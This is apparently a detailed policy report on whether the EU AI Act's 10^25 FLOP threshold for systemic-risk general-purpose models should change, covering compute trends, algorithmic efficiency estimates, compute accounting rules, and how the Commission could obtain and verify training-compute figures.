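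*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives a similar result over a longer period, from the mid-2000s to 2025. The performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips in a common 16-bit number format doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled about every five years. These rates imply that performance per dollar grew roughly 41% a year.

If computation per dollar grows 49% a year, a dollar buys 3.3 times as much after three years. A budget that bought 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would buy 1.3 × 10^25 in 2026, which is above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest data centres, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the whole site trained one model at 40% of peak performance, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than five hours.

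Cheaper chips explain only about a quarter of the growth in frontier compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from spending, as the cost of training frontier models rises about 3.5-fold a year. To rely on hardware efficiency under Article 51(3), the Commission would therefore have to go beyond falling chip prices and show how efficiency has affected who trains models of this size and how large frontier models have become.

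### How fast methods improve

Better network designs, training procedures and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers usually express this improvement as the yearly fall in that compute.

The older standard estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of models from 2012 to 2023. Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives an updated 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold. Ho also acknowledges a serious weakness in the study, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time.

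More recent studies of existing models give higher rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from using more compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, where each generation was trained with a single recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and *e*^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

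The result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to estimate *k*. Llama 2 implies a fourfold fall each year, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold fall. Each generation's estimate is based on only four models.

Aaron Scher found even faster progress in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For several capability levels, Scher measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each level fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These figures describe how quickly developers can catch up with an existing capability, and they are noisy because few models reach each level. In a comment on the post, Scher accepts that leaving out proprietary models without good compute estimates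 is a weakness, but expects the omission to make the estimated rates of progress too low.

Experiments give much lower rates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without individual algorithmic improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The combined saving was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the individual savings would have predicted 21.7-fold.

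The largest gain in efficiency came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with Transformers, the type behind today's language models, and it grew with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this gain to 2023 compute levels and added estimates for other improvements. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

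This finding means that companies with large compute budgets have gained more from new methods than those with small budgets, which makes compute a better guide to which developers lead. It also means that a rate of improvement measured near the frontier may not apply to models a thousand times smaller.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger modern models whose advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. For the threshold, the sensible starting point is the methods of 2023.

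*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the newest experiment. The researchers combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. The compute needed for a given score fell 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han tested the models on fairly easy questions and did not study reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains of the last two years.

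Some comparisons of algorithmic progress mix estimates for training models with estimates for running them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates and finds that they agree closely, at about three- to fourfold a year. But one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the computation needed to run models, so it doesn't show how much training compute a given capability requires.

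The table shows how far apart the estimates are after three years.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Fall over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs, 2019–2025 methods | 1.57-fold (1.49–1.65) | 4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training runs, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | 9-fold |
| 2024 study by Ho and others | Existing models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold (1.5–64) | 27-fold |
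| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark results and compute estimates | 6-fold (1–50) | 216-fold |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Judgement, including later training stages | 10-fold (2–50) | 1,000-fold |
| MIRI, median | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 4,100-fold |

The low figures probably understate recent progress, because the experiments behind them were small and left out reinforcement learning. The high figures may partly reflect small models learning from larger ones. Ho and colleagues' estimate is the best one to use as an example, because it covers recent models and doesn't depend on a single capability level, but the Commission shouldn't treat it as precise.

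### The threshold after three years

The table shows where the Commission would have to set the threshold in December 2026 to preserve either the level of capability or the position relative to the frontier that 10^25 FLOP represented in December 2023.

| | Older rates | Latest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in efficiency | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| Yearly growth in frontier compute | 4.5-fold | 5-fold |
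| Threshold for the same capability, December 2026 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Threshold for the same position, December 2026 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

At the older rates, the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen 27-fold since 2023, while frontier compute has grown 91-fold. The latest rates give a 216-fold fall and a 125-fold rise. At those latest rates, a threshold that tracks a fixed capability and one that tracks frontier compute would now differ by a factor of 27,000, though both were the same in 2023.

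The fixed-capability threshold would have fallen below the 10^23 level for general-purpose models during 2026 at the latest rate, compared with early 2028 at the older rate.

The fixed-capability calculation is also less reliable. Epoch's interval for the growth of frontier compute gives a threshold between 6 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP, while Ho and colleagues' range for efficiency gives one between 8 × 10^19 and 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission chose the fixed-capability approach, it would have to defend a threshold that is uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000.

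The frontier approach has its own problem because the trend and the known training runs imply different thresholds. In December 2023, the threshold was a fifth of the largest run. A fifth of Grok 4's compute is 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in the JRC compute study, while a fifth of the forum post's guess is 2.6 × 10^26. The trend-based threshold of 1.25 × 10^27 would keep that ratio only if some company has trained a model with more than ten times Grok 4's compute. The Commission should find out whether one has before it relies on the trend, because the presumption would cover no models if the threshold were above the largest actual run.

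### How far behind the frontier 10^25 FLOP is

The formula from Ho and colleagues also gives a rough estimate of how much less capable a model is when it is trained with less compute. If two developers use equally good methods, ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to capability on the formula's scale. The frontier had been advancing by 0.55 a year, so that gap equals about eight months of frontier progress.

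If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a new model trained with 10^25 would be about 14 months behind the frontier, and one trained with 10^26 about six months. The 14-month gap would be 10 or 17 months if *k* came from a single Llama generation instead of the average. If the largest model took 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the gaps would grow to about two years and 15 months. These are estimates for typical models, and a developer with unusually good methods could do much better.

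Compute still seems to separate new models fairly well when the differences are large, but it does much worse with models of different ages. At Ho and colleagues' rate, two models trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, one in December 2023 and the other in December 2026, would differ in capability by about 0.89, roughly the difference they found between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The presumption treats the two 10^25 FLOP models alike.

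The evidence for a link between compute and capability is also partly circular. Developers of many closed models don't publish enough to estimate training compute directly, so Epoch AI inferred it for models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro from their benchmark scores. Those estimates assume the link, so they can't be used to test it. To check how well compute predicts capability, the Commission would have to use only models whose compute it knows from hardware records or from published model and dataset sizes.

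### How newer training methods weaken the link

When legislators chose 10^25 FLOP, most of a language model's capabilities came from pre-training, and more pre-training compute improved the model fairly predictably. Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has since weakened.

Reinforcement learning is the main reason training compute may no longer identify the models the law aims at. The model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which developers train in this way, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Developers can count the operations in reinforcement learning, but each one may improve the model much more, or much less,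 than an operation in pre-training. Ho found too little public data to estimate how quickly methods for the stages after pre-training are improving.

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, and was the most capable model in their table. Epoch estimated that GPT-4.5 used about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. On these figures, a threshold of 10^26 in August 2025 would have missed the leading model, while 10^25 would probably have covered it. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is imprecise, and Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-5 might have been above 10^26. GPT-5 is still the most important case for the Commission to check before it raises the threshold.

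A larger training run does not always produce a markedly better model. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements its competitors had made.

Developers also use extra training compute to save money later. For any amount of training compute, a certain balance of model size and data gives the best result. A developer that expects heavy use may instead train a smaller model on much more data, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han write that frontier models may use up to 100 times as much data for their size as that balance requires. Such a model has a higher FLOP count than a more balanced one of the same capability, so its compute makes it look more advanced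 than it is.

Distillation has the opposite effect. In an early example that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the model it imitated, with about 3% of the training compute. If a developer could achieve the same with a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the copy would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall well below the threshold, unless the law also counted the original's compute. However, distillation mainly helps developers catch up, since the small model learns what a larger one can already do. It therefore undermines a threshold meant to find the most capable models less than one meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability.

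Synthetic data can also hide compute. A large model writes or improves the text used to train a smaller one, and published estimates of the smaller model's compute often leave out what the larger one used. Two models with the same reported compute may therefore have needed very different amounts in total.

Compute spent when people use a model adds nothing to the training total. A reasoning model can write a long analysis before answering, or make several attempts and choose the best, so the same trained model can solve harder problems for a customer who pays for more computation. If two models have the same training compute but only one can make good use of extra thinking time, both fall on the same side of the threshold. Erben and colleagues also point to self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. Most of the computation then goes into running the model, even though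 the purpose is to train it.

### Experiments that would measure efficiency at scale

The best way to measure an improvement is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Researchers call this an ablation. It separates the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, which a comparison of existing models does not.

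A weakness of these experiments is their small scale. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformers had about 29 million parameters, and Patel and Han stopped at 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the threshold. Some improvements help equally at every size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* includes layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, among these. The effect of other improvements depends on size, so they may look useless in a small test but prove decisive in a large model.

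For their main comparison, Patel and Han trained 49 models, one for each combination of seven recipes and seven datasets. Training each model with 10^25 FLOP would take 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP in total, about as much as training Grok 4 took. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Epoch estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it cost $30 million, 49 runs at 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $400 million at the same price per FLOP.

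Removing improvements one at a time would be cheaper. Testing ten improvements this way would take 11 runs, one with all of them and ten that each leave one out, and would cost about $90 million at the same price. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the savings from separate improvements don't simply multiply, and testing every combination of ten would take 1,024 runs.

Each version also needs its own tuning. If researchers remove an improvement but keep settings chosen for the full recipe, such as how strongly each training step changes the model, the result may look worse than it should. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a thorough search for the best settings becomes infeasible for much larger models. Repeating runs to measure random variation takes even more compute.

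A more realistic study would stop at 10^23 FLOP. All 49 runs would then cost about $4 million, or $12 million if each were done three times, excluding tuning. Adding runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would raise the cost by about a tenth and show whether the gains grow with scale. Researchers would still have to extrapolate by a factor of 100 to reach the threshold, compared with a factor of a million from Patel and Han's largest runs.

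Such a study should include reinforcement learning, which the existing experiments leave out. Researchers could start from one pre-trained model, give copies of it different amounts of reinforcement learning, and compare the gains with those from spending the same compute on more pre-training. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for tests that isolate the effect of data. Leading developers already run many such experiments before a large training run, so the Commission could learn much from their results without paying for new runs.

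## Who holds the compute figures and how they can be checked

Developers have the best records of how much compute each model took. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented, and outside researchers work from what developers publish. Any figures the Commission uses to amend the threshold will therefore come from either a company's own calculation or an outside estimate.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

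Developers normally calculate the number of operations from the hardware they used or from the size of the model and its training data, rather than counting each one. The European Commission accepts both methods in its July 2025 guidelines.

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training time in seconds and *H* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. *U* is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reach.

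The parameter-based method needs only two numbers:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. Each of these parameters requires about two operations per token to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the model.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more, largely because the formula leaves out the operations that relate each token to the others in the text.

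The hardware-based method gives a similar result. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and utilisation of 38 to 43%. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, so at 40% utilisation the total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two methods usually agree less well than this. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4 (± 0.68) in 23 comparisons using Epoch AI data. One reason is that outsiders often have to guess the utilisation. If they know the chip-hours but can only place utilisation between 30% and 50%, their highest estimate is 1.7 times their lowest.

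Counting the wrong parameters can cause a much larger error. Some models contain many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the active parameters, which is below the threshold. Using all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

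The parameter-based method can also miss most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. When DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the total. Language models also produce many attempts during reinforcement learning, so a provider has to include the compute for generating them.

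The hardware-based method has to use the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second when each number takes up half as many bits. If a developer trained a model in an 8-bit format but used the 16-bit peak speed, the result would be about half the true figure. Under the guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever the format.

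### What the Commission counts

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples of what to count toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold and what providers can leave out.

| Include | Can leave out |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly updates the model's parameters, as in pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and adversarial tests that don't improve the model |
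| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merged or built on | Training a "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
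| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The compute used to generate synthetic data also counts, even if the developer discards the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to include the compute for all 100.

Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate synthetic data, because developers can reuse the data for other models and auditors can hardly tell which model produced it. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The industry request to stop tracking this compute therefore has some technical support but conflicts with the recital.

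The exclusion of parent models matters most when one company distils another company's model, because the company distilling it doesn't have to add the parent model's compute to its own total. It would still have to count the compute used to generate any private training data.

For models outside the systemic-risk class, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as only the compute that directly updates the parameters. A provider has to use the broader definition to check whether its model belongs in the class. If the Commission compares models on both sides of the threshold, it needs to make sure all the figures follow the broader definition.

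Providers can use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and they are expected to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and still be within the permitted margin.

A 30% error in a compute figure matters little to the choice between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26 FLOP, but it can decide whether a particular model is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues, who focus on the choice of threshold, would let providers leave out minor activities that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked for them. The guidelines contain no such general exemption.

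Activities that use little compute can still improve a model noticeably. In one stage of training Tülu 405B, the Allen Institute for AI taught the model to prefer better answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, but raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

### Providers

A provider knows its chip-hours, utilisation, parameters and training data, and can use them to estimate the compute for every stage of training. The Commission gets some of this information through notifications.

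Under the guidelines, providers should estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, so that they can notify the Commission in time. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life in case it crosses the threshold.

The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider calculated it. These details are enough to count models above the threshold but may not be enough to check the estimate. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the training time, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and basic facts about the model's architecture.

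An early notification also contains a forecast, since the provider may later extend the run, stop it early or add more reinforcement learning. The guidelines don't expressly ask providers to correct the figure after training. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification about three to four weeks before training, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. The Commission would need the final figures to analyse the threshold.

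Providers must document more models than they must notify to the Commission. Annex XI, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to record the compute, training time and energy consumption of a general-purpose model, and the AI Office can ask for these records. The records could give the Commission figures for many models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, which it would need if it considered lowering the threshold. But providers of free and open-source models outside the systemic-risk class are exempt from the documentation duty if they meet certain conditions.

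The Commission has little power to obtain figures for models that companies keep off the EU market. A developer might train its largest model only for internal research or sell it only in China or the United States. Such a model could help show the state of the art, but the Commission would probably have to rely on the developer's cooperation or outside estimates.

### Information requests and evaluations

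Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for its documentation and any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, and the provider risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

Training compute clearly falls within this power if it determines whether a provider should have notified the Commission. The Commission could ask for chip logs, utilisation records and cloud invoices to check, for example, a claim that a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Asking every provider for detailed records just to study the threshold would be harder to justify, because the purpose wouldn't be to assess their compliance.

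The Scientific Panel's power to request information through the Commission may offer a better legal basis. Article 91(3) allows such requests when the Panel needs the information for its tasks, which include advising on classification. The paragraph appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to the Panel's tasks under Article 68(2), which sets out the criteria for selecting experts. The tasks are in Article 68(3). A company might rely on the error to resist a request, although the purpose of the provision is clear.

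Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Companies must calculate compute to do this, so the requests may already have produced some useful figures.

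If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate systemic-risk models to investigate risks at EU level. Article 92 does not list general study of the threshold as a ground for evaluation.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, officials can ask for source code, the model's parameters and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and this access can extend to everything the provider's employees can see. They can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the officials do.

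Officials can't tell from a finished model how much compute went into it. They could count its parameters, but they would need training records to find out how many tokens it processed or how many attempts it made in reinforcement learning. Evaluations are more useful for measuring the model's capabilities, which the Commission could then compare with the reported compute.

### Cloud companies

Cloud companies have records that could confirm or contradict a provider's figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says they already collect data on chip types, chip-hours, network connections and power use for billing and other commercial purposes.

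At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours in the 16-bit format. A customer that rented only two million couldn't have trained such a model on those chips alone, while one that rented ten million could have, but might instead have used most of them for experiments or for running finished models.

Software can help distinguish these uses. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But researchers haven't systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work, and the classifiers are less accurate when a developer spreads training across several cloud companies.

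Cloud records also do not cover training in a developer's own data centres. For the largest models, this gap may matter more than any classification error.

Article 91 applies only to model providers. The Commission can use it to ask Google about Google's own models, but not to demand the records of Google's cloud customers. Erben and colleagues write that the legal authority to obtain cloud data is unclear and that getting the data may require new legislation or voluntary cooperation. Cloud companies may refuse in order to protect their customers' confidentiality. It would be simpler for the Commission to ask the model's provider for its cloud invoices.

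The United States briefly had broader reporting rules under a 2023 executive order, which covered computing clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold could perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers the order evidence that cloud reporting is administratively feasible, but nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to evade the rules.

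### Epoch AI's public database

Epoch AI estimates training compute from what developers publish about parameters, training data and hardware. Its database is the most useful public source for assessing the threshold because it covers many companies and lets others check the assumptions. The European Commission cited Epoch when it put the cost of training a model with 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros.

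Epoch can't require anyone to give it information, so its coverage depends on what companies disclose. If developers publish less about their largest models, Epoch's estimates become least reliable for the models where the Commission needs them most. Epoch also infers some estimates from benchmark scores, and those can't be used to test whether compute predicts capabilities.

The Commission should also avoid treating the JRC compute study and Epoch's database as independent sources. The study uses Epoch data to compare estimation methods and make forecasts, and one of its four authors, Jaime Sevilla, is Epoch's director. Agreement between them therefore adds little evidence that a figure is correct, though the overlap is not a reason to distrust either source.

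The Commission could check Epoch's database by comparing its estimate for each notified model with the provider's final figure, and could publish the average error without naming the models. If the estimates were within a factor of two and not consistently too high or too low, the Commission could use them with more confidence for models that providers have not notified. If they were consistently too low, it could adjust for that.

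### Academic researchers and outside evaluators

Academic researchers can calculate compute for open models whose developers publish the training details, but they rarely have access to the records of closed models. They can also measure how efficiently different methods use compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did in small training experiments.

Outside evaluators know more about what models can do than about how companies trained them. Those hired by a provider may see unpublished information, but their contracts usually limit what they can disclose. Under Article 91, the Commission can request this information from the provider but not directly from the evaluators.

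The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. Under the 2026 implementing regulation, it must consider any contracts between the expert and a provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel without a separate selection procedure.

The AI Office is also working on how to judge the evaluators that providers use. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores could help the Commission decide how much weight to give capability results, but evaluators would still need access to training records to supply compute figures.

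### Using confidential figures to justify a general rule

Enforcement will give the Commission better figures than any outsider has, but the Commission may not be free to use or publish them all. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

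The case against reusing the figures rests on that last rule and on Article 91. If officials requested a figure to check a provider's compliance, the provider can argue that officials must delete it after the check. Using it to redesign the threshold would also be a new purpose that the request didn't mention.

The case for reuse is somewhat stronger. Article 78 mainly restricts disclosure, and the Commission can analyse figures internally without disclosing them. The same Act also empowers the Commission to amend the threshold. Article 78 has no ban on reuse as direct as the one in EU competition law, where Regulation 1/2003 expressly limits the Commission to using information from its investigations for the purpose for which it was acquired.

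The EU courts haven't decided this question for the AI Act. The Commission could reduce the risk by telling providers in advance that it will use notified figures to review the threshold, or by asking for their consent. Requests through the Scientific Panel could also state this purpose. But under the European Commission's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* (2025), the rapporteur and contributors would see the figures only for a limited time. The other panel members would have to rely on their analysis.

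Publishing the figures is more difficult, because a company's exact training compute can reveal its budget, its efficiency and how quickly it is scaling up. Many providers would therefore claim it as a trade secret. The Commission could instead publish the number of models in each compute range, for example that 60 models used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and 25 used more. But if only one model had exceeded 10^27 FLOP, competitors could probably guess which one.

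The 2026 implementing regulation allows the Commission to disclose some confidential information when there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. That rule covers proceedings that may lead to a fine, but it doesn't mention preparing delegated acts.

If someone challenged the new threshold in court, the Commission would need a sound factual basis that the judges could review. The General Court can examine confidential documents and decide whether the other side should see them. But Parliament and the Council would have to decide months earlier whether to object, so the Commission would need to publish enough of its totals, methods and margins of error for them to judge the proposal.

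### Checking self-reported figures

These figures are weak mainly because most come from companies with an interest in the result, or from outsiders who can't see the records. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported compute figures, and none has an independent technical way to check them. The civil society letter of November 2026 asked the EU to build this capacity.

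Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report the results of both calculation methods. Suppose a provider calculates 8 × 10^24 FLOP from its parameters and tokens, but 2.8 × 10^25 from its hardware records (20 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation). The hardware figure is 3.5 times as high, well outside the usual difference between the methods. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments on the same chips, but officials would know to ask the provider about the gap.

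The guidelines currently let providers choose one method for estimating compute. Requiring them to report results from two methods would be only a partial check, because both figures would come from the same company. Chip invoices and electricity bills would be harder to falsify. The energy figure in the provider's documentation may not help, since Annex XI allows a provider that doesn't know its energy consumption to estimate it from compute. An energy figure estimated this way can't independently confirm the compute figure.

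Another remedy is to look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could reveal only large omissions. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a model trained with twice as much compute scores only about 0.12 higher, which equals two and a half months of frontier progress. A model would therefore hardly stand out if its provider reported half the true compute.

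Unusual results can also have legitimate causes, such as distillation or more efficient methods, so Erben and colleagues would treat such results as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a false report.

Unreported training runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a database of large computing clusters and their owners. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for 90 days could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, so its owner would be an obvious company to ask. The database would not show what the owner actually trained.

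Meters built into AI chips could eventually provide better evidence. H100s already have counters that track operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak protection against deliberate tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. On that estimate, even if work had begun in April 2026, they would not be widely used before late 2031.

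Employees can warn the AI Office early about false compute figures and undisclosed training runs. An engineer might know that a company left reinforcement learning out of its total or split one training run between two accounts. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff at both AI providers and cloud companies, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, but employees in the United States, where many of the largest developers are based, may not be covered.
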